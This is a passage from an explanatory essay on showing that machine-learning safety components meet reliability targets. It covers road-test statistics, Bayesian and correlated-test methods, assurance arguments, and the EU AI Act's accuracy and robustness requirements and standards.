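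| True rate of false braking | None allowed in 300,000 km | One allowed in 474,000 km | 22 allowed in 3.15 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the target | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half the target | 22% | 31% | 95% |
| A tenth of the target | 74% | 92% | Over 99% |
| A sixtieth of the target | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The team therefore has to choose between a long test and a design that is much better than the target. The makers of a learned system mostly have to estimate this margin, whereas a bridge engineer can calculate a bridge's safety margin. If the team expects a failure rate of half the target, it will need to plan for a test of millions of kilometres or improve the design before testing starts.

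### Retraining after a failure

If the brake fails the test, the team can't keep driving until the average looks better. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending a test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck, so α rises above 5%. Testing one version after another has the same problem. If ten versions are all just worse than the target, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

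Because retraining adjusts all the parameters together, a model that has learned not to brake for one shadow may start braking for another. So the kilometres driven with the old version don't count as a test of the new one. The team also can't test the new version on the scenes used for retraining, because it has already learned from them.

Software reliability growth models do use data from a series of versions, extrapolating the trend in failures as developers find and fix faults. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted several of these models to 51 months of reports from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The better models predicted a median distance of between 7,000 and 8,000 miles to the next disengagement, when a human driver takes over. Such forecasts are useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues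 warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe enough. The latest update could have made the car much worse, and the trend wouldn't show this until the next failure.

### Failure rates too low to test

Very demanding targets require an impossible amount of testing. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and their software would have to stay the same throughout. Testing the railway target of one failure in a billion hours would take 1,000 trains more than 340 years.

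Two 1993 papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, give the classic argument that testing alone can't establish such low failure rates for software. Zhao and colleagues treat the point as well known. A long record without failures also gives limited assurance about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of doing so for another t hours.

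Redundancy lets a team test each of two channels against an easier target, such as one failure in 1,000, with a few thousand cases. But showing by testing that both channels fail together only once in a million cases would still take about three million cases. Without that many, the team needs a design reason to believe that the channels won't fail together.

### Letting design evidence count

Bayesian inference lets a team combine design evidence with test results. The team starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and updates it as results come in. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, but the conclusion depends heavily on their choice of prior when a test produces few or no failures.

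Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. For example, engineers might state that they are 90% confident that a car's rate of fatal accidents is no higher than some goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least confidence that the car has met the target.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the target p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the engineers' goal ε is a rate 100 times lower. For a test without deaths, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. The calculation is easiest in odds:

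1. Before the test, the odds that the car meets the goal are 9 to 1.
2. For 95% confidence, they have to be 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1.
3. A car at the goal drives n miles without a death with probability e^(−εn), and a car at the human rate does so with probability e^(−pn). Driving n miles without a death therefore multiplies the odds by e^((p − ε)n).
4. Setting this equal to 2.1 gives n = ln(2.1)/(p − ε), or about 69 million miles.

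The result depends strongly on the prior confidence:

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| Ordinary test, no prior | 275 million |

Good design evidence can thus replace three-quarters of the driving, but a team with less than about 50% prior confidence has to drive further than the ordinary test requires. A death during the test also greatly increases the distance required. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles. With 90% prior confidence, one death then raises the distance their formula requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because, under the least favourable prior after a death, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that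 the tested car doesn't meet it.

#### Where the prior confidence comes from

It is hard to justify 90% confidence, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety system that uses no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A robustness certificate for the learned model would help much less, because it covers only small changes to particular inputs. Zhao and colleagues describe the problem of supporting such strong prior beliefs as unsolved.

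This is a serious objection for self-driving cars, because the method can use design evidence only if somebody has it. The objection matters less when the target is modest. Zhao and colleagues also consider a robot that inspects offshore rigs. If the robot is allowed to fail once per 1,000 miles and its makers are 90% confident that it fails only a tenth as often, it needs only about 830 miles without a failure, compared with 3,000 in the ordinary test.

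#### Tests that depend on each other

All these calculations assume that tests are independent, which is often wrong. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one video frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this dependence with two numbers: x, the overall probability of failure, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. When the tests are independent, λ equals x.

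Suppose x is one in 1,000 and λ is 0.9. Failures then come in runs of ten on average, so a run starts only about once in 10,000 tests. To rule out such a system at 95% confidence, a team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure instead of 2,995. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 passes with probability 0.9999, however many tests the team runs.

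Even a slight suspicion of dependence can therefore limit what testing achieves. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that failures tend to cluster. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed confidence rises, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. A system with even a small failure rate should eventually fail, so a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the people running them are overlooking failures.

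A second paper by the same researchers, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that the confidence does not collapse if the software might have no faults. With 70% prior confidence that the software is fault-free and a 5% suspicion that failures cluster, it levels off at about 93%. That may help with simple software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, but not with a learned model, which always gets some inputs wrong. The paper also finds that a few isolated failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that failures are possible and don't always come in clusters, though each failure adds a great deal of testing.

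These are worst cases, so testing is still worth doing, but they are a reason to vary the tests and to check that testers would notice a failure, for instance by planting faults.

### Sampling from a model of the operating domain

The calculations also assume that the tests match the conditions of use, which was the mistake of the two testers who each chose their own mix of dogs and cats. Wiesbrock proposes drawing test cases at random from a probabilistic model of the operating domain. For a self-driving train, it works roughly as follows:

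1. Engineers list what the train can meet, such as types of line, signals, weather and people near the track, and divide each feature into classes, such as gentle and tight curves.
2. They estimate how common each class is, and describe how features depend on each other. High-speed lines have no tight curves, for example, and fewer pedestrians are about on rainy days.
3. An algorithm turns these estimates into a probability for every combination of classes.
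4. The testers draw combinations with those probabilities and fill in exact values, such as the radius of a curve. They then build each case, usually in a simulator.

The second step makes the method practical, because nobody could write down a separate probability for every combination. It also produces a document that a customer can read and dispute before testing starts.

Random sampling gives a fair average but few examples of rare conditions. If rainy nights make up 10% of use, a sample of 2,995 cases will contain about 300 of them. Even if the system handles all 300 correctly, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that it fails on at most 1% of rainy nights, which is ten times the overall limit. The same problem applies to groups of people. To show that a train meets Wiesbrock's limit of one missed person in 100 million for every skin colour, a team would need about 300 million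 cases without a miss for each group. With a limit that low, the team would again need design evidence.

### Weighting local robustness by use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine how often each kind of input occurs with how robust the model is near it. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and estimate two things for each one: the probability that the next input in use falls into the region, and the fraction of inputs there that the model gets wrong. The overall probability of an error is then

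sum over regions of (probability of the region × fraction wrong in the region).

Suppose that 90% of inputs fall in regions where the model gets one in 10,000 wrong, 9% in regions where it gets one in 200 wrong, and 1% in regions where it gets one in ten wrong. The overall error rate is 0.00009 + 0.00045 + 0.001, or about 1.5 errors per 1,000 inputs. About two-thirds of the errors come from the rarest regions, so the team knows where to improve the model. A region contributes no errors if a certificate covers every input in it and the label is right.

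The method is better suited than robust accuracy to estimating reliability, because one bad version of an input among a million hardly affects the result. The result is reasonable for natural variation but too optimistic against an attacker.

Each region must also be small enough for all its inputs to have the same right answer. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that this is realistic for common image datasets, where pictures of different classes are several times further apart than the distances used in robustness research. Estimating how often inputs fall in each region is harder, because even a huge collection of pictures will leave nearly all the regions empty. The result depends on how the team estimates the frequency of the empty ones.

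### Whether a target carries over to new conditions

A system that meets its target in one condition may miss it in another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests this on detectors that find cars in lidar data, the three-dimensional points measured by a laser scanner. Each detector consists of four networks with different random seeds. The detector rejects a detection if the networks' predicted positions for the car differ too much or their confidence scores are too low. A stricter threshold rejects more false detections, but also more real cars.

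The researchers chose a threshold that kept the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below 1% in one condition, and then tested the same threshold in another. They compared near with far objects, clear weather with rain, and two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. When they treated every lidar frame as an independent test, the threshold did not always carry over:

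- One threshold chosen on nuScenes exceeded the 1% limit on KITTI in all five random divisions of the data.
- Some changes of distance also broke the limit, though not in every division.
- Rain broke only looser limits, which the researchers had included for exploration.

According to the usual measure, the detector's uncertainty separated right from wrong detections as well in rain as before. But wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections before any were rejected. The same threshold therefore let more of them through, which a team that checked only the usual measure would have missed.

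Thresholds that met the 1% limit on false detections in the new condition also rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector can meet such a limit by accepting almost nothing, so the target also needs a limit on missed cars.

Frames from the same recording show the same cars on the same road, so they are not independent. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis, counting each recording as one test. At the 1% limit, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 recordings and testing it takes another 368, but nuScenes has only 150 in its validation set and KITTI has 45. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a clear answer when counted by frame, but only five did when counted by recording, all at the loosest limit of 10%. There are thus too few recordings to establish whether the thresholds carry over at the 1% limit.

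Testing every condition separately also takes a lot of data. Hawkins's road-sign detector has to work in 1,728 combinations of conditions. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each combination, a team would need to test the detector on more than five million independent images in total without a failure.

### Ways to shorten road tests

Given these costs, carmakers would like to drive less. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten the road test for a driving function:

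| Approach | How it saves driving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Work back from harm to behaviour | Allows for false brakings that hurt nobody | The probabilities may depend on each other |
| Split the behaviour into steps | Measures a more frequent event that comes before the failure | Figures from older systems may not apply |
| Test redundant channels separately | Gives each channel an easier target | The channels may fail together |
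| Accept less certainty | Lowers the confidence level or the safety factor | It is hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | Lets the test continue after a failure | It seldom shortens a test without failures |
| Bayesian statistics | Counts earlier evidence | There is no standard way to choose the prior |
| Demanding routes | Produce more failures per kilometre | Nobody has shown how to convert the result to normal driving |
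| Extreme value analysis | Estimates rare failures from near misses | The estimate depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Replay of recorded drives | Tests new software on old data | New sensors may need new recordings |
| Scenario-based testing | Stages or simulates rare situations | There is no agreed level of sufficient coverage |

Splitting a behaviour into steps and testing each one may not reduce the driving needed. An automatic braking system brakes for no reason only after it wrongly predicts a collision. Suppose it makes one wrong prediction per 1,000 km, and one in 100 of these triggers the brakes. Wrong predictions are frequent enough to count within a few thousand kilometres. But to show that at most one in 100 triggers the brakes, the team needs 299 wrong predictions without a false braking, and collecting those takes about 300,000 km, the same distance as the original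 test. The team saves driving only if it can use recordings from earlier cars, and then it has to show that the new system would make the same kinds of wrong prediction.

At 99% confidence, sequential testing can shorten the minimum distance only if the team accepts a more than 92% chance of failing a system that is good enough to pass. Its advantage is that the team doesn't have to start again after every failure, as long as it leaves the system unchanged.

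Extreme value analysis looks more promising. In earlier studies of ordinary driving, it estimated collision rates that agreed with accident statistics, using much less driving than the standard test. But the estimates were sensitive to the choice of measure, and near misses are informative only if they have the same causes as real collisions.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road testing. Even scenario-based testing, which many researchers expect to become the main method, needs data from real roads to show that the scenarios cover what happens there. Teams can combine approaches, for instance by replaying recorded drives and counting the wrong predictions, but each approach adds an assumption that needs justifying.

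### An assurance argument for the brake

An assurance argument sets out these assumptions and the evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments about systems that contain machine learning. A template starts with a claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The writers also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate, and then try to answer them. Dong and colleagues add that somebody must justify concluding that a system is safe because it meets its requirements, since the list of requirements may be incomplete.

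For the emergency brake, a short version might support the claim that false braking injures at most one person per 10 million km:

| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| One false braking per 100,000 km is rare enough | Traffic data suggest that one false braking in 100 injures someone | The data may come from slower traffic |
| The design should do about ten times better than that | The training data cover the operating domain, and the car brakes only if camera and radar agree | The same object may deceive both sensors |
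| The final version passed the test | It drove 300,000 km without a false braking, and nobody changed it during the test | The car's log may miss a false braking |
| **Weakest link:** the test drives match customers' driving | The testers drew the routes from a model of the operating domain | The model may leave out places that cause false braking |

The last claim is the weakest because the 95% confidence depends on it and the test result can't confirm it. Suppose that a certain kind of steel bridge causes false readings in both sensors on one crossing in 50, and that customers cross such a bridge every 1,000 km. The brake would then fire needlessly once per 50,000 km, which is twice the limit. A test car on routes with the usual number of these bridges would make about 300 crossings and have a 0.25% chance of passing, but it would pass on routes without them as long as nothing else caused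 false readings.

The other defeaters are easier to answer. The team can add a safety factor to the injury estimate, look for objects that deceive both sensors, and compare the log with video. The team can't choose a safety factor for a kind of bridge nobody has thought of, but it can ask people outside the project to choose some of the routes and keep counting false brakings after the car goes on sale. Ten thousand cars each driving 40 km a day cover more distance in one day than the whole test did, so they would reveal the fault quickly. However, customers would be exposed to the fault until the manufacturer fixed it.

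## What laws and standards require

Few laws state how accurate or robust a machine learning system has to be. Most instead require the developer to follow a design practice, take a measurement, set and justify a target, or only keep a record. For the melanoma detector, a design practice would be checking before training that the images cover every skin colour, and a measurement would be calculating recall on a test set. A justified target would be a minimum recall with a reason for the figure, and a record would be a signed test report. Which of these a law requires matters because a developer can keep flawless records of a poor detector.

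### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The Act's main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for recruitment or border control and the safety components of some regulated products. A melanoma app would normally be covered as a medical device. Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:

| Paragraph | Content | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1) | Systems must be designed and developed to reach an appropriate level of all three, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle | A target without a figure |
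| 15(2) | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods | None on developers |
| 15(3) | The instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics | A record of a measurement |
| 15(4) | Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies; redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, may achieve this | A target without a figure, and an optional design practice |
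| 15(4) | Systems that keep learning in use must limit the risk that biased outputs become new inputs | A design practice |
| 15(5) | Systems must resist attackers, where appropriate with measures against corrupted training data and adversarial examples | A target without a figure, and some design practices |

Although Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act uses the words "designed and developed", it concerns only the level of accuracy and robustness that a system reaches. A team that trains twenty versions and keeps the best one complies if that version is good enough, even if nobody had a reason to expect it to be the best. Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring design methods. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Annex IV requires the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market,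 to record the system's main design choices and the reasons for them.

The Act doesn't specify what level is "appropriate". Providers choose their own thresholds, but Article 9, on risk management, requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, so they can't pick a threshold to fit the results. Annex IV also requires them to explain why their metrics suit the system. The maker of the app that always answers "no" could truthfully declare 99.8% accuracy, which would satisfy Article 15(3). The app would still break Article 15(1), because a melanoma detector that finds no melanomas can't have an appropriate level of accuracy. It is much harder to say whether 80% recall would be appropriate.

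Measurement methods might eventually help. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, connects the benchmarks in Article 15(2) with EU laws on measuring instruments, such as shop scales. An inspector can check a scale with a reference weight, but nothing comparable exists for an image classifier. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by following the original instructions, models' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points.

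Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy that users can expect and any known circumstances that could change it. Under Article 26, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) that controls the input data must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A clinic that photographs moles with an unsuitable camera could therefore break the law even if the detector complies with it.

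Under Article 15(4), providers may use redundancy to achieve robustness, but they don't have to. Recital 75 describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system stop safely when it encounters an anomaly or leaves predetermined boundaries. Such a plan closely resembles the input monitors and fallbacks described earlier, but the Act sets no limit on how often a monitor or fallback may fail.

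"As resilient as possible" is probably less strict than it sounds. Article 8 ties the requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines that as accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. A provider is therefore unlikely to need a Lipschitz-bounded network. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also confirms that a system meeting the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

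Providers must also have written procedures for testing before, during and after development. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years and the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

### When the requirements apply

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the new dates are:

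- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products

*Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same dates and describes the timeline as fixed, so providers will have to comply on those dates even if the standards are not ready. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, although it is less clear how this applies to public authorities.

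The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains. They are covered instead by each industry's own laws, which will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. The makers of the automatic emergency brake therefore have to follow vehicle law, while the makers of the melanoma app will have to comply with Article 15 itself.

### What the European standards should contain

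Providers don't have to follow a standard, but they have a strong incentive to. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider that doesn't use such a standard has to set out its own means of complying.

In its 2025 request to the standards bodies, the Commission defines accuracy as the capability of a system to perform the task for which it was designed. It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. The accuracy standard they write must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure metrics and levels, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, it should also set out metrics and tools for particular types of system. The Commission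 specifies little about the robustness standard beyond requiring it to cover everything in Article 15(4).

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had gone into more detail in 2024 in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief that gives its authors' views and not an official position. The JRC accepted that a standard may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted standards to contain:

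- criteria and priorities for choosing accuracy metrics, thresholds and benchmarks
- methods for measuring accuracy reliably and reporting it
- criteria for choosing robustness measures
- the conditions and environments in which providers must test robustness
- requirements for evidence that the chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate and effective

The last item would make the biggest difference, because the provider would have to justify its target, not just state it. For the melanoma detector, a criterion might be that recall must be at least as high as that of the examination the app replaces, for patients of every skin colour. The provider would then need evidence of the doctors' recall as well as the app's.

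The JRC also explained that Europe couldn't simply adopt existing international standards, because many of them deal with risks to the organisation that uses AI, such as failing to meet its business objectives, whereas the Act protects the people the system affects. An app that misses melanomas in a small group of patients might hardly affect its maker's objectives.

### The European standard on accuracy and robustness

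CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations responsible, first planned a single document on accuracy and robustness, the draft European standard prEN 18229-2. It was the second part of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. An early entry in the German standards institute DIN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework*, dates the project from May 2025. The Serbian standards institute ISS's page, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, shows that a comment period closed on 6 January 2026.

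The committee then rearranged the series. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and Part 3 as "Human oversight". According to DIN, separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5) began on 4 August.

Sources still give Part 2 different titles. DIN's newer entry keeps "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes a document about transparency. StandICT.eu, on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page, and VDE, a German engineering association, both call it "Transparency". DIN's title is almost certainly left over from the earlier plan, since the old and new entries have the same work item number. The accuracy and robustness requirements belong to Parts 4 and 5, for which DIN lists no drafts. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector.

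So far, only one standard, EN 18286, gives a presumption of conformity with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A provider can therefore gain this presumption for its testing procedures, but not yet for the accuracy of its system.

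The timetable for the other two is tight. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), dated 23 October, the public enquiry on the quality management standard was still a few weeks away. That standard took about 11 months to go from enquiry to legal effect, under what the organisations called an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. At the same pace, drafts on accuracy and robustness would have to go out for enquiry by about January 2027 to take effect before 2 December 2027. The Commission's 2025 request had already replaced an earlier deadline because of delays, and the new deadline, 31 August 2025, has also passed.

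Until then, providers can use national guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published guides on accuracy and robustness, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* summarises. The accuracy guide advises providers to choose metrics that suit the system's purpose and risks, keep test-set information out of tuning, and attach a measure of uncertainty to the system's outputs. This advice is sensible and addresses some of the ways a test score can be misleading, but following it doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

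### International and industry documents

Several international documents could help fill the gap, and some industries have their own rules. The status of each standard except ISO/PAS 8800 is as Portail Qualité listed it in July 2026.

| Document | Use | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Series published | Measurement |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | In development | Measurement |
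| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety of systems with AI | In development | Design practices and safety evidence |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in 2024 | Design practices and a justified target |
| EASA's learning assurance | Aviation | Guidance | Design practices, with measurement at each stage |
| FDA guidance | Medical devices in the United States | Part draft, part final | Measurement and records, with targets for later changes |

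Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. These include the bounds and verifiers described earlier. Part 2 helps a team produce a certificate, but the team still has to decide which set of perturbations matters.

ISO/IEC 4213 has a similar role for accuracy. It covers how to measure performance but does not set a required level. An earlier technical specification with the same number covers only classification. Two narrower standards, on evaluating language-processing and computer vision systems, were also in development in July.

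Functional safety, the subject of ISO/IEC TS 22440, is the part of a system's safety that depends on a protective function working correctly, such as a guard that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. An earlier report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI technologies by how far engineers can show that they are safe. Existing safety standards are enough for some, others need additional methods, and for the rest no adequate methods are known. Even before testing, this classification gives designers a reason to choose a simpler component.

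ISO/PAS 8800 covers a vehicle component from its safety requirements through data and training to monitoring on the road and, like AMLAS, requires an assurance argument that the component is safe enough. It takes the component's required error rate as given, so a team can carry out every later step correctly and still build a dangerous car if engineers derived that rate wrongly.

#### Aviation

EASA's learning assurance regulates the development process more closely than any other document here. In ordinary aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this for the parameters of a neural network, so EASA applies the same discipline to the data and the training. In outline, the developer has to:

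1. state the operating domain, and derive requirements for the model and its data
2. collect and label the data, and check them against those requirements
3. choose and train the model, and record the reasons for each choice
4. verify the trained model on data kept separate from training
5. convert the model for the aircraft's computer, and verify that the converted model still meets its requirements

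The fifth step catches faults that a test of the original model would miss, such as errors caused by storing the parameters with fewer digits on the aircraft's computer.

EASA also expects a quantified guarantee of how well the model will generalise to new inputs. Generalisation bounds for ordinary networks are too loose to provide one, so developers will have to estimate performance mainly from independent test data. The process therefore gives an authority good reasons to trust how a model was built, but the evidence for its error rate still comes mainly from testing.

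#### Medical devices in the United States

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market through a procedure in which the manufacturer shows that its device is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The older device in effect sets the target, as in the vehicle safety principle that a new system should be "at least as good as the existing system". This is practical, but a weak early device can lower the standard for later ones.

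In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their data and development, and to report performance, including its statistical uncertainty and results for relevant groups of patients. For a melanoma detector, this would reveal if recall on dark skin had been calculated from only ten images.

A manufacturer that plans to retrain its model can send the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. For example, the maker of a melanoma detector might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if recall stays above 90% on fresh test images.

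This is a target set before the model exists. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning in use. Such a plan should also limit the number of attempts, since every extra version is another chance to pass by luck.

### Fixed thresholds or justified choices

Regulators disagree with each other, and with some researchers, about how far a standard should prescribe test methods and thresholds. A fixed method and threshold would let anyone check the result. If a standard named a test and required 95% recall on it, a provider couldn't switch to an easier metric or choose a smaller perturbation set. Buyers could also compare products. Checkable results matter more because the Act lets most providers of stand-alone systems outside biometrics assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

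Fixed rules can easily be wrong, though. If every diagnostic app had to give the right answer for at least 95% of its users, the app that always answers "no" would pass and a useful detector that scored 94.9% would fail. This supports Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' objection to uniform thresholds.

Fixed methods also go out of date. In 2020, testing with AutoAttack put the robust accuracy of 13 models more than ten percentage points below the published figures. Under a standard that prescribed the earlier attacks, the old figures would have remained acceptable until a committee revised the standard. That could take years. The Commission first asked for European AI standards in May 2023, and the one on accuracy is still at an early stage.

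Procedural rules avoid these problems by specifying how providers should choose and justify their own metrics and thresholds. But a provider can find a justification for whatever it happened to measure. SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians would have met a rule that required only a documented reason for each target, because SMIRK's developers could cite earlier research for the figure.

The JRC took a position between the two. It pointed out that a document containing only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity, because there is nothing definite to conform to. But it warned that a long list of requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were abstract. It wanted precise requirements for the process of choosing and testing, with results that an assessor can verify.

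This seems the most workable approach, provided that the rules also cover the statistics. A standard could require providers to fix each target before the final test, report how many versions they tried, and declare the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each important group. Consider the ten melanoma images from people with dark skin. Even if the detector recognised all ten, the provider could claim with 95% confidence only that recall for this group is above

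0.05^(1/10) = 74%.

To claim 95% recall, it would need 59 such images without a miss. The rule would work for any type of model and wouldn't go out of date when a better model appeared.

A procedural standard wouldn't settle whether 95% recall is enough, which is a value judgement. The provider makes that judgement first, within limits written by a standards committee. These committees work by consensus among companies, public authorities and other groups, and their decisions can be hard for outsiders to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission to make the process more open.
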